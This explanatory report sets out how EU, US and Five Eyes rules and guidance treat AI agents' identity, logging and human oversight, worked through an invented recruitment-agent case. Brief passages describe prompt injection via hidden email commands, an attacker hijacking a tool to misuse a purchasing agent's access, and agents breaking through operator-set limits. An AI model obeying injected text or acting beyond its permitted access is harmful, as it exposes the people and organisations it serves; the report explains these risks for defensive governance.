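# AI agent identity, evidence and human oversight: what the EU, the United States and the Five Eyes countries require

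## What the rules cover and which of them bind

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, approve purchases and write software, and an employer can let one reject job applicants without anyone reading the applications. The binding rules that apply to agents come from the European Union, the US federal government and the US states, and most were written for AI in general. Advice on agents in particular is newer, mostly from 2026, and comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. This advice is much more specific than the law, but it is voluntary unless a statute, order or contract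 requires compliance.

### How an agent works, and why older rules fit it badly

*NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary from Mondaq, uses email and calendars to show how an agent differs from an ordinary AI assistant. An assistant drafts an email, and a person reads it and presses send. An agent that runs a calendar accepts invitations, moves meetings that clash and sends the confirmations while its owner is offline.

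The calendar agent works in a loop. A language model receives the owner's instruction, such as to keep Thursday afternoons free, and whatever the agent has fetched so far, then chooses the next step. Software around the model carries out that step through a tool, perhaps by opening a colleague's calendar. The software returns the result to the model, which chooses another step, and the loop continues until the job is done. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from NIST, defines agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. The project it describes excludes models that answer only from their training data and models that only look up documents before answering.

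AI agents fit neither the access rules for staff, which assume a person who logs in, does a job and can answer for it afterwards, nor the rules for conventional software, which assume a program that will keep behaving as it did in testing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance issued by six Five Eyes agencies on 1 May 2026, makes a similar point when it says that governance mechanisms for human actors do not always carry over to autonomous agents.

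Part of the difficulty is the number of steps. To move one meeting, the calendar agent may read six diaries, write to two people and cancel a room, and nobody listed those actions in advance. The same instruction can produce different actions on different days, and the agent may work faster than anyone can watch. Text that the agent reads can also redirect it. An attacker who hides commands in an email may get an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware, a technique called prompt injection.

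People also tend to give an agent their own passwords, or run it inside their own user account, because that is the quickest way to get it working, according to Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo in NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. Other systems then cannot tell the agent's actions from the person's. In a hypothetical case in the joint guidance, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under an identity that the organisation trusts.

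Some agents start other agents to handle parts of a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the people who run the system cannot always see these chains of delegation. For example, one agent might plan a payment, a second retrieve the records and a third execute it. If the money goes to the wrong place, each agent may have stayed within its own limits, and the error may lie in how the agents worked together.

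### Who acted, what can be shown, who could have intervened

Suppose the calendar agent sends the notes from a confidential meeting to someone outside the company. The company, and perhaps a regulator, will need to find out three things.

Identity concerns who acted. The mail server should have recognised this particular agent, told it apart from its owner and from other software, and linked it to the person it was working for. Evidence concerns what the company can show. The main evidence is the log, a record of events that the system makes automatically while it runs. The compliance file is separate from the log and contains the documents that show the system meets its requirements. Human oversight concerns who could have intervened, and covers the arrangements by which people understand, watch, correct and stop a system.

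A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the agent ran under its owner's account, even a complete log will attribute every action to the wrong party. If the agent had its own credentials and an excellent log but worked through the night with nobody on call, the company can reconstruct the leak in detail but could not have prevented it.

Organisations can also require human oversight without getting it. Many rely on an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. Fisher and Galluzzo warn of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex, much as some victims of cyberattacks eventually approve one of the repeated login prompts on their phones. The log will then show that a person approved an action they never considered.

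Even specialists have not yet settled how to join these pieces. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public how to tie an agent's identity to a human's when a person approves an action, and how to make agents log their actions and intentions in a form nobody can tamper with.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the broadest binding instrument discussed here. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it on 13 June 2024, it entered into force on 1 August 2024, and it applies directly in every member state. It mainly regulates providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority in the course of their work. Obligations increase with risk. The Act bans a few practices, sets transparency duties for systems that deal with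 people or generate content, and places the strictest duties on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, or belongs to certain regulated products under Annex I.

None of this mentions agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated page on its help desk for the Act, explains that the Act covers them. The Commission accepts that the Act does not define an AI agent and that people use the term for different things. But it says an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model, one that can serve many different tasks, and will usually have some kind of interface, which makes the whole an AI system. The Act's definitions of general-purpose AI models and AI systems therefore cover agents, and the rules for both apply.

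The text seems to support this. The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) includes varying levels of autonomy and outputs that can influence an environment. The Commission describes agents broadly, requiring only that they take in information from their environment and act on it, for instance by calling a software function. The six agencies' joint guidance describes them more narrowly, as systems with loosely specified objectives and long-term plans. The difference has little effect under the AI Act because no duty depends on whether a system counts as an agent.

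It is still uncertain how the rules work once they apply, for example where one system ends and the next begins when several agents cooperate. The Commission calls its considerations "only preliminary at this stage", and a help desk answer does not bind a court. The Commission is more definite on two points. Providers may need to build safeguards into agents to comply with the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards its designation as a model with systemic risk, which brings risk management duties for its provider.

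#### The 2026 amendment and the current dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable. It is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for listed uses would have begun to apply. Guides from before that date, and many web pages since, still give 2 August 2026 as the start date for those duties, which is now wrong. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text of the Act and is easier to read than the amending regulation.

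The Act's original prohibitions and its article on AI literacy have applied since 2 February 2025. The amendment softened the literacy article, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. Two further prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material.

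Transparency duties under Article 50 apply from 2 August 2026. They matter for any agent that writes to customers or applicants, because people must be able to know that they are dealing with an AI system. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as such. For systems on the market before 2 August, this marking duty applies from 2 December 2026.

High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to the recitals, the legislators postponed these duties because technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were late. The postponement is the amendment's most important change for agents, because the postponed duties include automatic logging and human oversight. A company that runs a recruitment agent in the EU today therefore has no duty under the AI Act to keep the logs it will need in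 a year's time. It still has duties under data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place.

If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Later copies of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not help makers of agents much, because they often replace models and add tools, and at some point such a change will probably count as significant.

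The amendment does mention "Agentic AI" in a new Annex XIV, which lists the codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine. Agentic AI appears there as an example of emerging technology. The entry does not define the term and creates no duty for anyone who builds or runs an agent.

### The joint guidance

Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries wrote the joint guidance of 1 May 2026: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, the Australian Signals Directorate, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for organisations in government, critical infrastructure and industry that design, develop, deploy or operate AI agents, mainly agents built on large language models.

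The document only gives advice, using words such as "should" and "recommend", but it can be stricter than the law. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give it broad or unrestricted access. Under the AI Act, a company may use an agent for recruitment if it and its supplier meet the high-risk duties in time. An employer who followed the six agencies' advice exactly would probably not let an agent decide on job applications at all.

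### NIST's work on agents

NIST is a federal standards body and does not regulate companies. Its guidance is voluntary unless a law, an order or a contract makes it binding, most often for federal agencies and their suppliers. In February 2026 it launched a programme for agents that prioritises industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The programme is meant to lead to voluntary guidelines, according to a commentary in Mondaq, so the commentary overstates the launch when it treats it as the moment the risks of agents became a matter of regulatory compliance.

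The draft paper by Booth and colleagues appeared in the same month and was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April. It drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST drew on those responses and on talks with industry to write ten design principles for agent identity, which it published on 27 October 2026 in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. A practice guide with worked examples is due after demonstrations in company and consumer settings.

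Two other NIST publications from the autumn matter for agents. On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, the digital passes that software presents to get into other systems. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA together issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent, without instruction, breaks through the limits its operator has set. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, though deployers can use them too. The joint guidance, which the NSA and CISA helped to write, came out five months earlier, although the National Law Review commentary *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the October practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agentic AI.

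### US federal rules and the change to "super intelligence"

Presidential orders and White House memoranda bind federal agencies and affect private companies mainly through contracts. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 on the agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum requires minimum practices, including human oversight, for uses that seriously affect people's rights or safety. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about defence against cyber attacks. According to the summary, the appropriate agencies are to give priority to protecting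 national security systems, military information systems and civilian government systems.

A third measure changes only the vocabulary, but it can confuse anyone who searches for the rules. On 29 September 2026 the president signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines SI as the same technologies that "artificial intelligence" covers in the existing federal statute, and it does not require agencies to rewrite earlier regulations or contracts.

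An "SI agent" in a NIST document of October 2026 is therefore the same thing as an "AI agent" in one from February, and the term implies no level of ability. AI developers generally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond that of humans. The definition may change, since the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one for Congress to enact. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported on 6 December that some agencies still write "AI". A search for federal guidance on agents should include both terms.

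### US state laws

State legislatures make the US rules that most directly bind private employers and software companies. These laws differ in what they cover, whom they bind and when they take effect, and a company with applicants in several states may have to follow several of them. For example, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and bars them from using it in ways that discriminate.

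The federal government prefers a single national approach. On 16 December 2025, the Federal Register (2025) published an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so state laws continue to bind unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Binding or voluntary | Addressee | Date |
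|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: prohibitions and AI literacy | Binding | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; two newer prohibitions from 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act: transparency duties | Binding | Providers and deployers of systems that interact with people or generate content | 2 August 2026; marking by systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties, listed uses (Annex III) | Binding | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
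| AI Act: high-risk duties, regulated products (Annex I) | Binding | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
| Joint guidance of the six Five Eyes agencies | Voluntary | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents | 1 May 2026 |
| NIST draft paper on agent identity | Voluntary, draft for comment | Agencies, companies and standards bodies | February 2026 |
| NIST guidelines on identity and access tokens | Voluntary unless a law, order or contract makes them binding | Organisations that issue or rely on tokens | 15 September 2026 |
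| Incident practices of NIST, the NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Organisations that train or evaluate agents; also usable by deployers | 16 October 2026 |
| NIST design principles for agent identity | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents, and standards bodies | 27 October 2026 |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Binding | Federal agencies, for their own use of AI | April 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Binding | Federal agencies | 2 June 2026 |
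| "Super intelligence" order | Binding, on wording only | Federal agencies | 29 September 2026 |
| US state laws | Binding within each state | Depends on the statute; in the Illinois example, employers | Depends on the statute; in the Illinois example, 1 January 2026 |

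## Finding out which rules apply and who is responsible

The rules that apply to an agent depend on what it does, where, and to whom, so a company needs those facts before it reads the legal texts. It first lists the agent's actions, the systems it touches and the people it affects. It then identifies where people use the agent and its outputs, classifies the use, and finally assigns each duty to a named organisation.

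The firms and figures in this example are invented. A US company, the seller, offers a recruitment agent built on a language model from another US firm, the model maker. An employer uses the agent in Dublin, London, Sydney and California, and has a separate local company in each place. The four offices receive 2,000 applications a month: 500 in Dublin, 700 in London, 300 in Sydney and 500 in California. The agent ranks the candidates, books interviews with those near the top and drafts rejection emails for the others, which a recruiter can send in a single batch.

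### Listing what the agent does

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that a provider should first list everything its agent does to the outside world. Most agents share the same basic design, so a provider can tell little from the design about which rules apply. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk under the AI Act, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties, even if both use the same model and software.

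Their taxonomy sorts common agents into nine categories. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to nearly all of them.

| Category | Typical actions | Main EU rules, besides the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, looks up orders, issues refunds | Transparency duties; high-risk if it feeds credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks CVs, schedules interviews, drafts rejections | High-risk |
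| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency duties; product security law if the code goes into digital products |
| Finance and accounting | Processes invoices, triggers payments | High-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Writes to prospects, runs campaigns | Transparency duties; platform law if it publishes on platforms |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Transparency duties; copyright law |
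| IT operations | Detects and repairs faults | Security law for essential services; high-risk in critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | High-risk; medical device law |
| Personal assistant | Manages email, calendars and travel | Transparency duties |

The taxonomy marks the whole healthcare category as high-risk, which is too broad, since an agent that only manages a clinic's appointments is unlikely to be a medical device. An agent can also fit more than one category. The seller's product is a recruitment agent, but it keeps calendars and writes emails much as a personal assistant does.

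For that reason, Nannini and colleagues recommend that the provider check whether each of the agent's tools processes personal data, connects to a physical product that generates data, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. Together, the answers show which EU laws apply.

The seller's list would start with the employer's applicant database, where the agent reads applicants' data and writes its rankings. This tool affects every applicant. The calendar tool also affects recruiters and managers, and the email tool affects people who may not realise that an AI system wrote to them. All three tools process personal data. If the agent also reads applicants' replies, the EU's rules on the confidentiality of communications apply alongside the GDPR.

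The list has to be updated whenever the agent changes. If the employer later lets the agent post vacancies on a jobs platform, the platform rules may also apply, and nobody will notice unless whoever connects the new tool also updates the list.

### Where people use the agent and its outputs

The AI Act can apply to the seller even though its address is in the US. Under Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the Act covers providers that put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

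The Act covers the seller as a provider because it supplies the Dublin company, which is a deployer. The London company is outside the EU and generally outside the Act as long as it recruits for London. But if its recruiters run the agent on applications for a Dublin vacancy and send the ranking to the manager there, the London company becomes a deployer under the Act for that vacancy, because the manager uses the output in the EU. An employer with shared recruitment teams should therefore record where each job is located as well as which office handles it.

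How much the Act covers also depends on company structure. Article 2 applies to deployers established in the EU, with no condition on where the output is used. If one Irish company ran the agent for all four offices, the Act would on its wording cover all 2,000 applications. With separate local companies, it covers the 500 in Dublin and whatever the other offices handle for Dublin.

The case is harder when a person living in Cork applies for a job in London and receives the agent's rejection at home. Article 2 extends the Act to affected people located in the EU, but it does not settle whether the ranking is "used" where the recruiter relies on it or where the applicant feels its effect. The recruiter's location seems the more natural reading, but a cautious employer would not base its compliance on that.

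Because the seller is outside the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative if the agent is a high-risk system. The representative is a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out the seller's obligations on its behalf. The EU's general rules on product supervision contain a similar requirement, and Nannini and colleagues think most US providers of agents have not yet dealt with it. If an Irish reseller brought the agent to the EU market under the seller's name, the reseller would be an importer and have duties of its own.

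Neither the United Kingdom nor Australia has an equivalent of the AI Act. In London and Sydney, the employer has to follow ordinary discrimination and privacy law, and the joint guidance is only advice. The California office has to follow US federal employment law and state rules.

### Classifying the use

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* includes a checklist for classifying a product. The provider first confirms that the product is an AI system and establishes its intended purpose. The provider then checks it against the regulated products in Annex I and the uses listed in Annex III, looks for an exemption, and finally checks for a transitional rule.

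A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider intends, as shown in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If a brochure promises a shortlist within minutes, the provider will struggle to argue that the product is only an administrative assistant. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so it clearly covers an agent that ranks applicants. The resulting duties apply from 2 December 2027.

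Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the seller could not avoid the high-risk class by requiring a recruiter to confirm every decision, because human involvement does not change what a system is for. Human oversight is one of the conditions for running a high-risk system lawfully. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after its statutory deadline of 2 February. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

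#### The exemption and the bar on profiling

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that at least one of these descriptions fits the system:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
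- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The seller would probably choose the last description and argue that the agent prepares a list and a recruiter decides. This argument is weak because a recruiter with 500 applications may never reach the bottom of the list.

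The exemption would not apply in any case, because a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for instance to predict performance at work. Ranking candidates is profiling because it predicts how well each would do the job. A tool that only checks whether every application has a CV attached does not evaluate anyone, so it could probably keep the exemption.

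The seller might then try to split the product into three agents, for ranking, booking and drafting, and seek exemptions for the last two. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would assess the three agents as one AI system if their joint outputs materially influence decisions about individuals. The Commission expressly applies this to agents that coordinate linked actions. If the combined system is high-risk, its components would not keep their individual exemptions.

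Separable functions can stay outside the high-risk category. A booking tool that offers free times to candidates a recruiter has already chosen may qualify for the exemption. A tool that gives the best times to the highest-ranked candidates depends on the ranking, and Nannini and colleagues place any scheduling based on applicants' attributes within point 4(a). A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system.

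### How a customer becomes a provider

Initially, the seller is the provider and the employer is the deployer, and the seller has most of the high-risk duties. Article 25 can transfer those duties to a customer, distributor or other third party. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online version of the amended text, sets out three ways such a party becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

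One way the Dublin company can become the provider is by putting its own name on the agent and presenting it to applicants as its careers assistant. The two firms may still agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.

Another is a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the employer connects the agent to a service that scores video interviews, and the seller never assessed that combination, the employer has probably become the provider. Switching on a tool that the seller had already tested and documented would not have that effect.

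Agents can also change without anyone modifying them. An agent that stores what it learned from earlier rankings may gradually start to rank differently. Nannini and colleagues regard this drift as the hardest case, because a provider that cannot detect it cannot show that the system is still the one it assessed. Article 25 does not help here because it depends on a person having made the change, so responsibility would presumably stay with the seller.

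The easiest way to become a provider by accident is to change a system's purpose. Suppose the Dublin office had never bought the recruitment agent and had instead told its general office assistant to rank the applicants. This new use would make a previously non-high-risk assistant high-risk, and the employer would take on the provider's duties even if it had written no code.

When the provider role moves, the original provider must cooperate. Under the amendment, this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the assistant's terms of use could therefore leave the Dublin office with all the duties and no right to the information it needs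 to fulfil them. An employer should look for that sentence before giving a general-purpose agent any recruitment work.

Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell such general-purpose agents either to exclude high-risk uses, by contract and by technical blocks, or to design for the most demanding use they can foresee. They doubt that a general disclaimer is enough when the product makes high-risk uses easy. This seems right, because sales material also counts towards the intended purpose, and a disclaimer carries little weight if an advertisement shows the product sorting CVs.

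### The model maker's separate duties

The language model inside the agent comes under a different chapter of the AI Act. Its maker is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and its duties do not depend on what the seller builds. It must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, comply with EU copyright law in training, and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. A model maker that sold its own recruitment agent would have both sets of duties.

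The seller has to include the model's known limitations in its own assessment of the agent. Nannini and colleagues add that the seller's duty to manage risk extends beyond what the model maker's documentation discloses. For example, if the model ranks people with foreign names lower, the seller must deal with that even if nobody told it.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The amended text expressly includes suppliers of AI models. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose models.

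A seller that retrains the model can become a model provider too. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used for the original training. Few companies that adapt a large model for recruitment will come near that amount.

### The same firms under the joint guidance and US law

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address their advice to developers, vendors and operators. Advice on design is mainly for developers, advice on development for developers and vendors, and advice on deployment and operation for vendors and operators. The seller is both a developer and a vendor, and the employer is an operator. The guidance has no separate category for a company that makes only the model.

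The joint guidance uses "operator" to mean whoever runs the agent, while the AI Act uses it as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. A contract clause that makes "the operator" responsible for supervision is therefore clear under the guidance's definition, but under the Act's definition it could refer to any of these parties.

US federal employment law has no special roles for AI. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and the statutes on age and disability bind employers and employment agencies, whatever tools they use. They can also cover a software company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a claim that Workday, whose software screened applications, had acted as an agent of the employers. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated. "Agent" here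 has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts for another. Memorandum M-25-21 would be relevant only if the customer were a federal agency.

Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have similarly treated a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, even if the screening is automated. That company could therefore be held responsible for discrimination in California even though the employer makes the hiring decisions.

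| Firm | AI Act | Joint guidance | US federal employment law | California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Developer, in part | No specific role | Developer of AI under AB 316 |
| Seller | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer and vendor | Possibly the employer's agent | Possibly the employer's agent; developer of AI under AB 316 |
| Employer | Deployer | Operator | Employer | Employer; user of AI under AB 316 |

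#### California's AB 316

AB 316 is a California statute that took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies when someone sues over harm that AI allegedly caused. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose a rejected applicant in California sues because the agent ranked people over 50 lower. Under AB 316, the employer, the seller and the model maker cannot defend themselves by arguing that the agent arrived at this pattern by itself. They can still dispute that the ranking led to the rejection, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or say that another firm bears part of the fault. The applicant still needs a legal claim, such as age discrimination, because AB 316 does not create a new right to sue.

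The statute applies only once there is a lawsuit, whereas the AI Act assigns duties before anyone is harmed. But European regulators have reached much the same position on autonomy. Nannini and colleagues cite February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority, under which an organisation that deploys an agent and decides its purpose remains responsible for how the agent handles personal data, however autonomously the agent acts.

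### Permitted by law, advised against by the agencies

The AI Act allows high-risk uses if they meet certain conditions, while the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The guidance advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. It also suggests considering whether a simpler solution would work or whether the task is necessary.

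The two positions concern different risks, so they are less opposed than they look. The AI Act classifies a system by the harm it could do to people's health, safety and rights. The six agencies are mainly concerned with security, which includes how much an attacker or a malfunction could do through the agent's access. A booking agent that can read every calendar and send email from every mailbox may matter little under the Act and still be dangerous in the agencies' view. One of their examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings.

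Of the recruitment agent's actions, booking interviews comes closest to what the agencies recommend, provided the agent sees only the calendars it needs. Ranking candidates is hard to call low-risk or non-sensitive, because it uses personal data and affects people's livelihoods. Rejection emails are hard to reverse, because a candidate who receives one by mistake may accept another job before anyone corrects it.

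An employer that followed the advice strictly would let the agent book interviews and have recruiters read the applications. At three minutes each, 2,000 applications a month would take 100 hours to read, which is less than one full-time job across four offices and therefore affordable. With ten times as many applications, the reading would take about six recruiters, and many employers would prefer to keep the ranking and meet the AI Act's conditions for it.

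Nobody would fine an organisation for ignoring the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, although a claimant might cite that advice as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The organisation could still follow the rest of the guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, so they seem to expect that some organisations will use agents for more than low-risk tasks.

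### When agents call other firms' agents

Allocating roles works best when every firm knows the others. Suppose the seller's agent searches an online directory for help and finds another company's agent that verifies university degrees. The seller's agent asks it about a Dublin candidate with an engineering degree from India. The verification agent wrongly answers that no such degree exists. The candidate falls from eighth place to the bottom of the list, and the seller's agent drafts a rejection.

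The verification company can say it offers a general service and never intended it for recruitment. The seller can say the error came from a tool it had never tested, and the employer can say it followed the instructions for use. All three statements may be true. The written agreement that Article 25 requires does not exist, because the seller's agent chose the supplier while running. Nannini and colleagues conclude that such suppliers fall almost entirely outside the AI Act's categories, and that the Act merely encourages them to cooperate.

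Even the number of AI systems involved is unclear. According to Nannini and colleagues, it depends on whether the agents are on the market separately or work only as parts of one product. The verification agent is on the market separately, so it is a system of its own. Under the Commission's draft guidelines it may also be part of a single high-risk combination, but the passage on combinations deals with classification and does not identify the combination's provider. The seller is the most likely provider because the ranking carries its name. Until a court or regulator confirms that, each company may assume that another one checked the answer's accuracy. AB 316 would not settle the matter in California either, because the companies could still blame one another, though not the AI.

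The most practical remedy is in the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. It recommends restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, forbidding them to delegate work without approval, and stating in the organisation's policies who is legally accountable and who owns each risk. With such a list, the seller knows every supplier before the agent calls it and can sign the agreements that Article 25 requires, but the agent can no longer find new tools by itself. The employer can then add a column to the inventory naming the company responsible for each action and each tool.

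## Giving the agent an identity

The employer's inventory now names a company for each of the recruitment agent's actions, but the mail server and the applicant database still need a way to recognise the agent when it connects. Rules and guidance use "identity" to mean three things: a credential, which lets other software recognise a particular agent; disclosure, which lets people know they are dealing with an AI system; and registration, which puts a system on an authority's list. The joint guidance and NIST's papers, both voluntary, deal with credentials. The AI Act requires disclosure and, for many high-risk systems, registration, but it does not mention credentials for agents.

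| Meaning of "identity" | Who relies on it | Where it comes from | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Mail servers, databases and other software | Joint guidance and NIST (voluntary) | A certificate for the agent in Dublin |
| Disclosure | People who deal with the agent | AI Act, Article 50 (binding) | A line in the interview invitation |
| Registration | Regulators and the public | AI Act, Articles 49 and 71 (binding) | An entry for the seller's product in the EU database |

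### Telling applicants that they are dealing with an AI

Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the seller must design the agent so that people who interact with it directly learn that it is an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. They must be told clearly and no later than the first interaction. A candidate who gets an email offering an interview cannot tell whether a person or an AI system wrote it, so the seller should not count on the exception. The simplest solution is a disclosure line at the top of the agent's emails that customers cannot switch off.

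Rejection emails are a harder case because the agent drafts them but a recruiter sends them, so the applicant is arguably dealing with the recruiter. But if the applicant writes back to ask for a reason and the agent answers, Article 50(1) applies to that exchange. A seller that puts the disclosure line in every message does not have to work out which messages count as interaction. The separate duty to mark synthetic text requires a mark that software can detect, so a readable line in the email does not replace it.

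Many applicants will receive no message from the agent before it ranks them. From 2 December 2027, Article 26(11) will require the Dublin company to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A sentence on the application form could do this. The employer could use the same sentence in London, Sydney and California at almost no cost. If it ever recruits in Illinois, the sentence would also be a good start on the notice that state already requires. California's law on bots, in force since 2019, covers sales and elections, not recruitment emails.

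### Registering the product in the EU database

Article 49 requires the provider of a high-risk system with a listed use to register itself and the system in the European Commission's Article 71 database before the system goes on the market. The entry gives the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the member states where it is available. Most of this is public, but entries for policing, migration and border control systems go into a restricted section, and critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally. Article 49 does not cover the regulated products in Annex I.

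Since the seller is in the US, its authorised representative can make the entry. The Dublin company does not have to register, because the only deployers that must do so are public authorities and those acting for them. A city council that bought the same agent would have to register its use.

The entry describes a product, so an applicant could look up who makes the agent and what it is for. But it does not identify individual running copies, so a mail server could not use the database to check whether the program asking to send an email is the Dublin agent, the London agent or an impostor.

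### Whether the AI Act implies a credential

No article of the AI Act requires a provider to give an agent its own key or account, but three of the requirements for high-risk systems come close to doing so.

Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically, with enough traceability for its purpose. A log that attributes the agent's emails to a recruiter would be poor evidence of that traceability. But the article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a match. This limit counts against reading a general identity requirement into Article 12.

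Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can stop it. If the agent runs inside a recruiter's account, IT staff may have to lock the recruiter out to cut off the agent's access. If the agent has its own credential, they can cut off its access without affecting the recruiter's. However, a provider could meet this requirement without a separate credential by putting a stop button in the software.

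The strongest argument for giving an agent its own identity comes from Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The protection must suit the circumstances. A provider would struggle to justify letting an agent open both the mailbox and the applicant database with one shared, permanent password. But Article 15 leaves the choice of method to the provider.

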